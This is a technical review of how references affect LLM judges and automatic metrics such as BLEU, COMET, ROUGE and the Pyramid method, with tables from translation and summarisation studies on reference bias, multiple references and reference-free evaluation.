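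In Krumdick and colleagues' data, judges accepted their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models, whatever kind of reference they had. The gap was particularly large when judges wrote their own reference or had none, and a human reference narrowed it. Badshah and Sajjad, however, found no significant preference for their own answers when judges had references.

### Requests with several acceptable answers

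On a finance question, the reference supplies a missing fact, but what it supplies is less obvious when the request is to rewrite a paragraph or draft a message. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 openly available judge models on 1,385 pairs of responses from five datasets. Two come from LLMBar, which tests whether judges can recognise which response follows an instruction. The other three are MT-Bench, part of Lyu and colleagues' HREF benchmark, and a set of summaries written to specific instructions.

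Accuracy here is how often the judge prefers the response that people preferred, averaged over both orders of presentation, so guessing scores 50%. The human labels came from the existing datasets, and the researchers had GPT-4o write new references, so the annotators can't have relied on those references. This makes the experiment a more independent test than the finance study.

| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
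|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's basic prompt | None | 72.3% |
| HREF's basic prompt | None | 72.5% |
| Shi and colleagues' own | None | 73.7% |
| LLMBar's, with a reference | Judge's own | 73.3% |
| LLMBar's, with a reference | GPT-4o's | 74.0% |
| HREF's, with a reference | GPT-4o's | 74.8% |
| "RefMatch": pick the response more like the reference | GPT-4o's | 77.7% |
| "RefEval": explicit instructions for using the reference | GPT-4o's | 79.1% |

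Adding a reference to the earlier prompts raised accuracy by only about two points. Shi and colleagues argue that the instructions in those prompts for using the reference aren't clear enough. Their RefEval prompt presents the reference as an example of a successful response, with instructions to check facts against it, compare how closely each candidate matches it and penalize content missing from it. The reference and these instructions together raised accuracy by 5.4 points over their own reference-free prompt. However, their individual results for the 11 judges average 80.0% with the reference and 75.8% without, a gap of only 4.2 points.

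Weaker judges gained more from a reference, as the formula predicts. The five judges that scored below 75% without a reference improved by 6.7 points on average, while the five that scored above 80% improved by 2.1 points. Llama 3.1 70B, the best judge without a reference, went from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen 2.5 14B lost almost a point. Weak judges also have more room to improve, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that missing knowledge is the cause.

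One result suggests that references do more than supply knowledge the judge lacks. Llama 3.1 70B also improved with references from Mistral Nemo, a much weaker model, from 83.2% to 85.0% on four of the datasets. Those references can't have contained much information that the larger model lacked, but they may have helped by showing what a response to the instruction looks like. In LLMBar's adversarial set, the worse response has an appealing tone or format but departs from the instruction, and even a plain response that does the task could make that departure easier to notice. This explanation is tentative because the gain is less than two points.

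GPT-4o scored 86.8% as a judge with no reference, while the weaker judges averaged 79.1% with references it had written. Someone who can use GPT-4o would therefore get better verdicts by letting it grade. The cheaper option of giving its references to weaker judges makes sense mainly when each item has many candidates, since GPT-4o has to write each reference only once.

### Human references and stronger judges

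Lyu and colleagues had earlier reported that, on HREF, methods using human-written responses as references agreed with people better than reference-free methods did. Because their annotators had not seen those responses, this is good evidence that a human reference can help with ordinary requests as well as questions with a fixed answer. Shi and colleagues' results on HREF don't directly confirm this, because they used GPT-4o's references there too. With HREF's own prompts, those references raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.2%.

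Strong judges gain little from references written by an equally strong model. GPT-4o scored 87.6% with its own references and the RefEval prompt, less than a point above its score without references. Its score fell to 84.6% with RefMatch, a prompt that has the judge consider only similarity to the reference. Weak judges had gained from RefMatch, perhaps because even a crude comparison was better than their own judgment.

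Shi and colleagues also tested human-edited references on LLMBar's 319 adversarial items. An expert rewrote 23 of GPT-4o's references without seeing the candidates or the human labels. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% with its own references to 88.4%, and GPT-4.1's rose from 86.7% to 88.6%. The researchers take this as a sign that even strong judges benefit from high-quality human references.

The evidence for this is thin. The 23 items came from those GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so editing their references could hardly lower its score. A rise of 1.6 points on 319 items is about five more correct verdicts. In the paper's full results, GPT-4o also scores 88.9% on the same dataset with its own unedited references, higher than with the edited ones. A fairer test would use a random sample of items, with human references for all of them.

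### Judges of 2026

Most of the judges above date from 2024, and newer models can solve many questions that those models failed. This raises s in the formula, so the gain from references on any fixed set of questions shrinks. References may still help on the questions a newer judge fails.

The few tests with more recent judges give mixed results. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for second-language teaching, tried Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 as judges. With an expert's reference in the prompt, the judges agreed with human labels at least as well as they did with a plain prompt. The best combination, DeepSeek V3.2 with the reference, reached a kappa of 0.75. But when the prompt included the reference and also instructed the judge to reason step by step, agreement was lower than with the plain prompt. The test covered only 48 tasks, which is too few to detect a small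 benefit reliably.

In October 2026, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak reported in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that a reference helped on questions with a single answer but was harmful on news summaries. The gain on questions is not surprising, because a judge given the only correct answer has little to do except compare the response with it.

Their tests of missing sources suggest that even a very strong judge will need a reference that contains facts found nowhere else in its input or training. On a dataset of claims that had to agree with a given text, the best judge without that text reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, and the worst judge with it reached 0.775. The three judges differed in price by a factor of 10 to 17, so a more capable model didn't make up for the missing text. A human reference can also contain facts the judge lacks, such as an unpublished company rule or a price that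 changed yesterday.

A reference can make a judge less accurate on questions that the judge can already answer. If a judge can solve every item and gives the right verdict 97% of the time on its own, a reference that limits it to 95% lowers its accuracy by two points. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before using it without them. Such a sample can also show where references lower accuracy, if someone checks the disputed verdicts instead of assuming that the reference is right.

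## What goes wrong when the reference is only one of many good answers?

With reference bias, a candidate can score higher than an equally good or better one just because it resembles the reference. Word overlap makes this easy to calculate. The F1 score for single words combines the share of the candidate that occurs in the reference with the share of the reference that occurs in the candidate:

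F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in candidate + words in reference)

Take "The meeting was postponed until Monday" as the reference:

| Candidate | F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting was postponed until Tuesday | 2 × 5 ÷ (6 + 6) = 0.83 | No |
| They put the meeting off to Monday | 2 × 3 ÷ (7 + 6) = 0.46 | Yes |

A wrong answer that matches the reference in every word except the one that makes it wrong can score higher than a correct answer that is worded differently. With any pass mark between the two scores, the judge accepts the wrong answer and rejects the correct one.

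A reference can also give only one reading of an ambiguous source sentence. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) gives the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could refer to either man. If the reference makes the proposal Mohan's, a judge that relies on the reference will reject a translation that makes it Ravi's, although the source allows both readings.

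Some of this unfairness cancels out over a test set. A candidate's score can be written roughly as

score = quality + b × resemblance + chance

where resemblance is how closely the candidate follows the optional choices in the reference, and b is the number of points the judge gives for that. If the reference happens to match one system's wording on one sentence and another's on the next, resemblance averages out like the judge's other random errors.

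But if the translators who wrote the references usually kept the word order of the source, and only one of the systems does the same, that system gains points on most items. Averaged over 1,000 items, a gain of 3 points per item is still 3 points, while the random errors almost cancel out.

### People who grade against a reference

People should be better than a formula at recognising that two sentences mean the same thing. Two studies of the same 100 Chinese-to-English machine translations reached opposite conclusions about whether a reference still biases human judges.

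Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, divided 25 assessors into five groups. Four groups were each given a different professional reference and rated from 1 to 5 how much of its meaning each translation expressed. The fifth group could read Chinese and compared the translations with the source instead. The researchers had picked sentences whose scores on a word-matching metric varied widely depending on the reference, so any bias should be larger here than on ordinary text.

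One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you." Assessors who saw the reference "But all this is beyond your control" gave it an average of 3.4, while those who saw "However, not everything is up to you to decide" gave it 2.0. Fomicheva and Specia treat the references as equivalent, but "not everything" is a weaker claim than "all this", so some of the lower ratings may have been fair answers to the question the assessors were asked.

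Over all 100 translations, pairs of assessors who had the same reference agreed slightly more (a kappa of 0.197) than pairs who had different references (0.163). The average rating varied between the four groups, from 1.98 to 2.74. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases assessors, and recommended grading against the source text.

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reanalysed these data in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* and found that errors had made the confidence intervals much too narrow. The corrected intervals for the two kappas overlap. They also noted that assessors who shared a reference could differ by as much as 0.97 in their average ratings, more than the 0.76 between the highest and lowest groups.

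That comparison is weaker than it looks, because it sets individuals against averages of five people, which should vary less than half as much. Judging by the spread among individuals, the four group averages would typically span only about 0.3 points if the references made no difference. So the references probably affected the ratings, unless the groups differed in some other way. But similar wording doesn't seem to be the reason, because the group with the highest ratings had the reference that shared the least wording with the machine translations (a BLEU of 0.11, compared with 0.14 to 0.17 for the others).

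Ma and colleagues then ran a more direct test. Professional translators corrected each machine translation while seeing only that translation and the source. Crowd workers then scored the machine translation against its corrected version and, in a separate run, against an ordinary reference. The corrected version should differ from the machine translation only where there was an error, so unusual but valid wording isn't penalized. If a translation scores well against its corrected version but badly against the ordinary reference, it has probably suffered from reference bias. The opposite pattern suggests that it got undeserved credit for wording similar to the ordinary reference.

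The two sets of scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.885 on the Chinese sentences and 0.854 on 70 translations from English to Spanish. BLEU's correlations with the scores against corrected versions were only 0.40 and 0.59. In each language pair, one outlier scored much lower against the ordinary reference. The Chinese outlier came from a mistake in the reference. In the Spanish one, the system translated "A straightforward man" as *Un hombre sencillo* (a simple man), while the reference said *Un hombre sincero* (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues considered both correct, so the low score reflects real reference bias, but one case in 70 suggests that such errors are rare.

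They reported "no significant evidence of reference bias", which is weaker than showing that there is none. They standardised the scores, which hides any penalty that applies equally to all translations. They also compared scores for individual translations and did not test whether a reference favours one system over another across a whole test set.

This last question came up in a dispute over WMT's 2019 contest, whose organisers reported that several systems translated German news into English as well as people did. Assessors had graded the systems' output and a human translation, using a second human translation as the reference. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, used BLEU to measure how similar these texts were to the reference. The best system's output scored 35.9, and the graded human translation scored 21.9. Assessors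 who rewarded similarity to the reference would therefore have favoured the system.

For 317 sentences, Toral had two translators and one non-translator compare the machine translation, the graded human translation and the reference with the German source. Both translators preferred the graded human translation to the machine's, one by 46% to 34% and the other by 57% to 35%, with the rest ties. They also preferred it to the reference, so the 2019 assessors had graded the human translation by its similarity to a worse one. Toral concluded that reference bias seemed to have played a role in the finding of parity.

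The evidence for this is circumstantial, because Toral also gave the assessors more context and used professional translators, whereas WMT had used crowd workers and researchers. Even without a reference, the non-translator preferred the machine's version to the graded human translation by 66% to 19%. The new evaluation also overturned the claim of parity for English to Russian, where WMT's assessors had not used a reference. The other changes can therefore reverse a result on their own, and only an experiment that varies only the reference could isolate its effect.

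### Metrics that favour the reference's style

The evidence for bias in automatic metrics is much clearer. Human translators often keep the sentence structure of the source, which gives translations a recognisable style called *translationese*. Freitag and colleagues compared three English-to-German systems that differed in how natural their German was. The simplest was trained only on sentences paired with their translations. The second was also trained on pairs made by *back-translation*, in which developers machine-translate ordinary German text into English so that the system learns to produce naturally written German. The third passed its output through a program that rewrites it to sound more natural.

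People who compared the translations with the source scored the plain system 84.5 out of 100, the system with rewriting 86.1 and the system with back-translation 87.8. Their BLEU scores with the standard references were 39.4, 34.6 and 37.9, so the worst system ranked first. With references that linguists had paraphrased, BLEU ranked all three in the right order, although only 0.2 points separated each from the next.

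In the 2019 English-to-German contest, the most frequent four-part match (counting punctuation) between the standard references and the system that people rated best was ", sagte er ." (", he said."), which occurred 28 times. A system gets such matches by leaving the phrase where the English sentence had it. Moving the phrase can be just as accurate and read better, but it loses the match. The system that people rated best came sixth by BLEU among their top seven.

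Unlike BLEU, newer metrics such as COMET receive the source along with the candidate and the reference. Gain and colleagues tested whether the source or the reference matters more to the score. They scored each of 6,902 known good translations, in 14 translation directions, three times: with its own source and reference, with a source from another item, and with a reference from another item.

A candidate's score should drop sharply when it is paired with the wrong source, because it is no longer a correct translation. The score should drop much less when only the reference is wrong, because the candidate still translates its source correctly. The table shows the average drop in score in each case, on each metric's own scale.

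| Metric | Loss with wrong source | Loss with wrong reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.042 | 0.435 | 10.43 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.408 | 0.610 | 1.50 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 9.24 | 12.36 | 1.34 |

COMET's average score fell only from 0.88 to 0.84 when the source was replaced with a completely different sentence, but to 0.45 when the reference was replaced. Changing the reference had the larger effect on more than 99% of the examples. XCOMET, which was also trained to mark individual errors, uses the source much more than COMET does. MetricX's average combines two different results, a ratio of 1.68 for translations into English and 0.99 for translations out of English. Gain and colleagues suggest that MetricX may rely more on whichever text is in English, but they can't confirm this because every pair they tested included English.

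A reference about an unrelated subject is an extreme case, and the training data for these metrics probably included few of them. The test shows whether the source or the reference has more influence when the two conflict completely, but not how many verdicts are wrong with ordinary references, which agree with the source on most points. A metric that relies heavily on the reference can still be accurate on average, but it is likely to fail on correct translations that differ from the reference.

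### LLM judges with a source and a reference

An LLM judge can read the source and is told to grade quality, so we might expect it to treat the reference as one example among many. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Source Language*, tested this on WMT22 translations by giving judges different combinations of texts. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5. System accuracy is plain pairwise accuracy over systems, and the last column is Kendall's tau between the judge's scores and human scores for single English-to-German translations.

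| Texts shown with the translation | System accuracy | Single items (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.759 | 0.181 |
| Source | 0.876 | 0.212 |
| Reference | 0.891 | 0.284 |
| Source and reference | 0.876 | 0.255 |

GPT-3.5 did best with the reference alone, and adding the source made it slightly worse. Its lead on single items was statistically significant in all three language pairs, but the lead in system accuracy was not. Huang and colleagues summarise each text's contribution by averaging its effect with and without the other text:

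source: ½ × [(0.876 − 0.759) + (0.876 − 0.891)] = 0.051

reference: ½ × [(0.891 − 0.759) + (0.876 − 0.876)] = 0.066

The gap was larger for Llama 2 7B, a small open model, where the reference contributed 0.159 and the source −0.030. The likely reason is that these models compared two texts in the same language more reliably than texts in two languages. Given the source but no reference, GPT-3.5 fully located only 55% of 50 obvious mistakes, such as wrong numbers and missing negations.

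Gain and colleagues object to concluding that judges should work without the source. A judge that never sees the source can't detect a mistake shared by the reference and the candidate. They think that leaving the source out because judges use it badly only builds that weakness into the evaluation.

Recent judges depend less on the reference. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to grade translations written for particular audiences. Adding a reference changed the judge's agreement with people by less than 0.07, in no consistent direction. Without a reference, the judge's ratings already correlated with those of native speakers at above 0.86 for French and Indonesian.

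References may still help when the right wording depends on specialised knowledge. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested texts with culture-specific expressions, for which the reference supplies an accepted translation. Giving the judge this reference raised its tau with human scores on all five qualities tested, for example from 0.41 to 0.46 for fidelity to the source. The paper calls the role of references "crucial", which seems too strong for gains of 0.02 to 0.05. At WMT25, a reference improved the o3-based rater TASER by about the same amount on single items.

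Summaries leave a writer more freedom than translations, since two good summaries of an article can differ in what they include. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested what information a judge needs to find errors in summaries. They used FRANK, a set of news summaries in which people have labelled each sentence as correct or wrong. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to find the errors in 632 sentences. It received the summary either alone or with the article, a correct human-written summary, or both.

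| Shown with the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference | 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong. Giving the judge the article raised precision by 0.195, but adding the reference took away 0.160 of that gain, or 82%, even though the reference was correct and the judge still had the full article. Precision fell entirely because of false rejections. The judge found more of the errors than it did with the article alone, but it also flagged more than twice as many correct sentences.

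Suppose an article reports that a bridge closed on Monday and that the mayor apologised, and the reference mentions only the closure. A candidate that includes the apology is accurate, but a judge that checks it against the reference will find no support for the apology. Kumar and colleagues think the judge relies on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in an article. The results fit this explanation, since the judge given both texts behaved more like the one given only the reference, but they did not measure the mechanism separately.

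The main result held in two repeat runs, with balanced accuracies of 0.619 and 0.627 when the judge was given both the article and the reference. But it comes from one dataset and one judge. The researchers ran the judge three times and flagged a sentence if any run produced a complaint about it, which raises the number of correct sentences flagged in every condition. They also varied only the judge's inputs and did not compare different instructions. A prompt telling the judge to treat the reference as one acceptable summary among many, and to check facts only against the article, might avoid much of the harm.

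The same judge did better with a reference on HaluEval, where each question has a single correct answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question alone, 0.852 with a supporting text added and 0.919 with only the reference answer added. Adding the reference to the supporting text raised balanced accuracy by 0.051. Most of the reference's advantage over the supporting text came from accepting more correct answers, as the judge caught 88% of the wrong answers with the reference and 85% with the text. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many.

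If judges do favour the reference because it is short, a shorter source might help. For answers written from retrieved passages, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found 91% of the errors, down from 93% with the full source, and false alarms rose from 3.4 to 3.7 per error-free answer. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each error it reported reduced false alarms to 2.9. They did not try either method with a reference in the prompt, so we don't know whether either would stop the judge from favouring the reference.

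However, the source has to be the right one. When the judge received the source for a different answer, it found 76% of the errors, up from 61% with no source, but false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. It was flagging more overall, and some of the extra flags happened to fall on real errors.

### The bias of judges without a reference

Removing the reference eliminates reference bias, but the judge still needs a standard for a good answer. On the HaluEval questions, Kumar and colleagues found that their judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when given only the answer, and 54% when also given the question. They suggest the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer, which then worked like a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

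Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a general argument of this kind. A reference-free metric M gives a score to any pair of source x and output y. For each source there must be an output that scores highest:

y* = the y that maximises M(x, y)

A system that always produced y* would get the best possible score, even if y* were bad. The metric is therefore a kind of translation or summarisation system, and using it to grade other systems favours those that resemble it.

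They tested this on two translation metrics, Prism-src and COMET-QE, and a summarisation metric, QuestEval. Prism-src scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns to it, so the researchers could search for the highest-scoring output directly. For the other two metrics, they used approximate methods, such as generating several candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one. They used these outputs as references and measured how closely each system's output resembled them. Across systems, this similarity had an average correlation of 0.95 with the Prism-src score, 0.92 with COMET-QE and 0.88 with QuestEval.

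These correlations could arise without bias. If the outputs a metric scores highest are reasonably good, better systems will tend to produce similar ones and also deserve higher scores. The scores of human texts are stronger evidence of bias. In German to English, Prism-src scored all but one of the systems above the human translation. Nearly all the summarisation systems beat the human summaries on QuestEval. COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings, showed less of this bias.

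In one German sentence, a man isn't ill but only has *einen mächtigen Kater*, a bad hangover. *Kater* also means tomcat, and Prism-src scored "he has only one powerful cat" higher than the correct human translation. A human reference containing "hangover" would have exposed the mistake.

Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics to study how systems behave, but not to measure progress. They acknowledge a weakness in their evidence: they used reference-based metrics instead of people to judge whether the highest-scoring outputs were good, and those metrics have the opposite bias. An earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues (2021) found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems too high for resembling its own output. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the metric has this preference even if it did not distort those rankings.

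The three metrics are older than today's LLM judges, but LLM judges may have the same bias. That would fit with how Kim and colleagues' reference-free judge underrated human translations at WMT26. Such a judge could penalize a system that learns to translate more like a person.

Gain and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, that evaluation should start by comparing the candidate with the source and use the reference only as added evidence. They suggest giving an LLM judge the reference only after it has assessed the candidate against the source, but they have not tested this. The judge could still prefer output like its own in the first step. A human reference can correct that preference only if the translator wrote it independently of machine output. WMT26's references do not meet this condition, so grading against them can itself favour machine-like wording.

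## Do several references, or better ones, remove the bias?

Researchers have tried to reduce the bias from one writer's choices by collecting more references, so that a good candidate is more likely to resemble one of them, and by collecting references that better suit the purpose.

### Combining several references

BLEU pools the references, so a word sequence in the candidate counts as a match if it appears in any of them. METEOR and BERTScore compare the candidate with each reference separately and keep the maximum score. ROUGE can use the maximum or the average.

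We can add a second reference, "They pushed the meeting back to Monday", to the earlier one, "The meeting was postponed until Monday". The table shows how three candidates score when we compare single words.

| Candidate | Pooled: share of its words in either reference | Maximum F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting was postponed until Monday | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| They put the meeting off to Monday | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
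| The meeting was postponed until Tuesday | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

The maximum score is high when a candidate is close to any one reference, so the candidate with the wrong day still scores higher than the correct paraphrase. The average score depends more on what the references have in common, including the day, and is slightly higher for the paraphrase. But a candidate identical to one of the references averages only 0.73.

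Pooling references can reward a mixture that nobody would write. "They pushed the meeting was postponed until Monday" isn't grammatical, but all its sequences of up to three words occur in one reference or the other, as do four of its five four-word sequences, so its BLEU is 0.95.

Averaging also has a limit. Suppose the choice of reference adds an error with variance σ² to a candidate's score, and the errors from any two references have a correlation of ρ. With k references,

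variance of the average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k]

If ρ is 0.3, seven references remove 60% of the variance, and no number of references can remove more than 70%. The remaining 30% comes from habits the writers share, such as keeping the word order of the source.

### References in a different style

Freitag and colleagues tried to change those habits. For the 2019 English-to-German contest, they had ten linguists translate the test set again and other linguists paraphrase both this translation and the standard one. In a trial on 100 sentences, the paraphrases differed little from the originals and barely affected the scores, so the researchers then told the linguists to make the paraphrases as different as possible. The table shows how well BLEU's ranking of 22 systems agreed with the human ranking.

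| References given to BLEU | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Standard translation | 0.72 |
| New translation | 0.76 |
| Both translations, pooled | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase of the standard translation | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the new translation | 0.77 |
| Both paraphrases, pooled | 0.79 |
| All four, pooled | 0.75 |
| The one of the four that people rated best, for each sentence | 0.79 |

A single paraphrased reference did better than all four references pooled. The paraphrases shared few word sequences with the systems' output, and the standard translations already contained most of the ones they did share. Adding paraphrases to the pool therefore hardly changed the scores, and systems still got credit for stock phrases.

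The rise from 0.72 to 0.79 corresponds to about eight of the 231 pairs of systems changing order. It matters more among the best systems, where the system people rated highest moved from sixth place to first. On the 2018 test set, paraphrasing raised BLEU's tau from 0.75 to 0.91. Paraphrasing also helped metrics that compare word vectors (YiSi-1 rose from 0.78 to 0.84 on the 2019 data), so the problem isn't limited to exact matching.

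People rated the standard translation 85.3 out of 100 for accuracy and its paraphrase 81.8. Freitag and colleagues suspect this is partly because free translations are harder to check against the source. Anyone choosing references by accuracy ratings alone would have rejected the paraphrase, even though it was the more useful set. Selecting the best-rated of the four references for each sentence did no better than using one paraphrase, and it misranked the three systems discussed earlier, which differed in how natural their German was.

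### Networks with billions of translations

In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) took the use of more references close to its limit. Their annotators wrote alternatives for short phrases, then combined these into alternatives for longer ones. For a Spanish phrase about the Italian prime minister, an annotator would list "prime minister", "head of government" and "premier", then reuse the list inside "the Italian …" and "the … of Italy". The choices multiply, so the number of complete sentences grows very quickly. For 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words, the annotators' combined networks of alternatives held a median of more than 200 billion English translations per sentence.

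The score is the distance to the nearest of these translations:

HyTER = fewest word edits that turn the candidate into a translation in the network ÷ length of that translation

A candidate in the network scores 0. The calculation uses the maximum rule, in the sense that only the closest reference counts.

But the networks were incomplete. Independent human translations were on average 19% away from the nearest path for Arabic and 34% away for Chinese. About half of the edits needed to close that gap were small, such as an optional "the", "this" instead of "that", or a different spelling. The networks also contained some bad English. When three people checked the paths closest to human and machine translations, at least one considered the path grammatical in 90% of cases.

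Dreyer and Marcu compared HyTER with the number of edits that experts needed to correct each machine translation. For single sentences, the correlations were:

| Metric | Arabic to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference | 0.512 | 0.464 |
| BLEU, four references | 0.675 | 0.608 |
| HyTER, combined networks | 0.647 | 0.668 |

On Arabic, four ordinary translations worked as well as HyTER's billions. HyTER did better on Chinese, and in both languages it separated human from machine translations more clearly than BLEU did. The comparison may favour HyTER somewhat, because both HyTER and the standard it was tested against count edits.

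Each annotator needed 2 to 2.5 hours per sentence. Adding a third annotator changed the distances by at most 1%, so two or three seem to be enough, but that still takes 4 to 7.5 hours per sentence, or at least 4,000 hours for a test set of 1,000 sentences. *Automated Paraphrase Lattice Creation for HyTER Machine Translation Evaluation* (2018) tested networks that a program builds instead.

### Quality and number on a fixed budget

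Few developers could afford such networks, so in practice they usually choose between a few good references and more cheap ones. Zouhar and Bojar (2024) studied this choice in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, using four Czech translations of English news. Two came from ordinary agencies, one from a high-quality agency and one from translation scholars. Zouhar and Bojar tested six metrics on pairs of machine translations that people had scored at least 25 points apart.

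| Reference | Average tau of six metrics, single items |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agency 1 | 0.129 |
| Ordinary agency 2 | 0.141 |
| High-quality agency | 0.154 |
| Translation scholars | 0.147 |
| All four, average score | 0.166 |
| All four, maximum score | 0.165 |

The differences are small. A tau of 0.129 means the metrics put roughly 56% of the pairs in the right order, and 0.166 means roughly 58%. Averaging over only two references, those from the second ordinary agency and the high-quality one, also gave 0.166, although that was the best of the six possible pairs of references. When Zouhar and Bojar drew references at random from a larger pool, which included corrected versions of the four translations, they found little further gain after about seven references.

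Simple metrics gained most. BLEU rose from 0.109 with its best single reference to 0.134 with the average of all four, still below the 0.171 of a version of COMET that uses no references. The corresponding version with references rose from 0.185 to 0.189. Switching from BLEU to a better metric would help more than adding three references.

A score can depend heavily on which single reference is used. In one example, a system translated the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" into Czech, and its BLEU score ranged from 10 to 100 depending on which of 13 good translations served as the reference. The best human translation gave the lowest score.

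The scholars had often restructured sentences to make the Czech more natural. Zouhar and Bojar think this made the scholars' translation a worse reference than the agency's, because the machine translations stayed closer to the English. This seems to contradict Freitag and colleagues, who found that free paraphrases made better references. The results may differ because Freitag and colleagues ranked whole systems, where random mismatches average out, while on single items one mismatch can reverse the order of two translations. But the Czech dataset was too small to test how well each reference ranks systems.

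For the budget question, Zouhar and Bojar set the four translations' costs at 1, 1, 2 and 3 units per sentence and their usefulness at 1, 2, 4 and 3. Their algorithm first buys the cheapest reference for every sentence. It then repeatedly replaces a reference with a better one or adds another reference for a sentence, until the budget runs out. A setting controls how often it does each.

With two or three times the minimum budget, buying some higher-quality references was better than buying a second cheap reference for every sentence. With more money, several references per sentence became worthwhile. Spending the whole budget on either quality or quantity was never best. However, the usefulness values came from the same data as the test, so another project would need a pilot study to set its own.

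### Counting facts across summaries

Several summaries of the same text can show which facts matter as well as how to word them. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) introduced the *Pyramid method*, which weights each fact by the number of reference summaries that contain it. In one example, all four summaries of the Lockerbie bombing mention that two Libyans were accused, three give 1991 as the year of the indictment, two mention a Pan Am jet, and one gives the death toll of 270.

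Suppose these are the only facts in the pyramid, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A candidate's score is the total weight of its facts divided by the highest total possible with the same number of facts:

| The candidate's two facts | Score |
|---|---|
| The accusation and the year | (4 + 3) ÷ (4 + 3) = 1 |
| The accusation and the Pan Am jet | (4 + 2) ÷ 7 = 0.86 |
| The year and the death toll | (3 + 1) ÷ 7 = 0.57 |
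| The accusation and a fact in none of the references | (4 + 0) ÷ 7 = 0.57 |

Wording doesn't affect the score, because people match facts by meaning. The second candidate loses little for choosing a less common fact. But a true fact that no reference mentions scores zero, just as an invented one does, so the method measures the choice of content and can't replace a check against the source.

Nenkova and Passonneau had ten human summaries for each of three sets of news articles, and scored each summary using pyramids built from one to nine of the others. With one reference, a summary's score could vary by up to 0.5 depending on which reference they used. They concluded that a pyramid needs at least five summaries. One summary about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 with a pyramid of three references but 0.52 with nine, because the larger pyramid gave high weights to several facts that the summary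 lacked.

In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of reference also changes the ranking of systems. They drew one human summary at random for each article, ranked the systems, and repeated this 100 times. On *SummEval*, which has 11 references per article, they ranked the original systems and four LLMs. The table shows the average tau between two such rankings.

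| Metric | Agreement between rankings, one reference per article |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-L (maximum) | 0.62 |
| METEOR | 0.76 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 |
| BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings | 0.86 |

For ROUGE-1, two draws agreed on about three quarters of the pairs of systems. In the worst case, tau was slightly below zero, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. ROUGE with the maximum rule needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore with one. The average rule was generally more stable than the maximum rule, probably because a single close match affects it less.

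A stable ranking can still be wrong, since a metric that always scored the longest summary highest would give the same ranking with any references. Casola and colleagues therefore also compared the scores with human ratings. On *SummEval*'s older systems, more references made the metrics agree more with human ratings of individual summaries. On GUMSum, a set of 48 documents from 12 genres with summaries from four LLMs, they had no effect on agreement or slightly reduced it. For LLM output, these results don't support the paper's conclusion that more references consistently improve agreement.

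The likely reason is that the human summaries were no longer clearly better than the candidates. Raters who didn't know which summaries were human generally scored the LLM summaries at least as high. Translation has a similar problem. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that human references came first in none of three WMT 2024 language pairs and that many contained errors, so adding a reference may also add mistakes.

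### References made by models

A model can write references far more cheaply than people can, and it can write a different one for each candidate. In *REVISEVAL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an LLM first revises the candidate to improve it, and the judge then uses the revision as the reference. The revision should differ from the candidate mainly where the candidate has a fault, as with the corrected translations that Ma and colleagues used.

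In one test item, the task is to write an ending to a story about a two-year-old cousin eating an apple. In the candidate ending, the cousin drops some apples. In the human reference, he chokes on the apple at a party. People gave the candidate 3.8 points. GPT-4 gave it 1 point both with the human reference and with no reference, but 3 points when the reference was a revised version of the candidate.

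Across four tasks, GPT-4's scores had these correlations (Kendall's tau) with human ratings:

| Task | No reference | Human reference | Revised candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.346 | 0.415 | 0.407 |
| Summarisation | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.336 |
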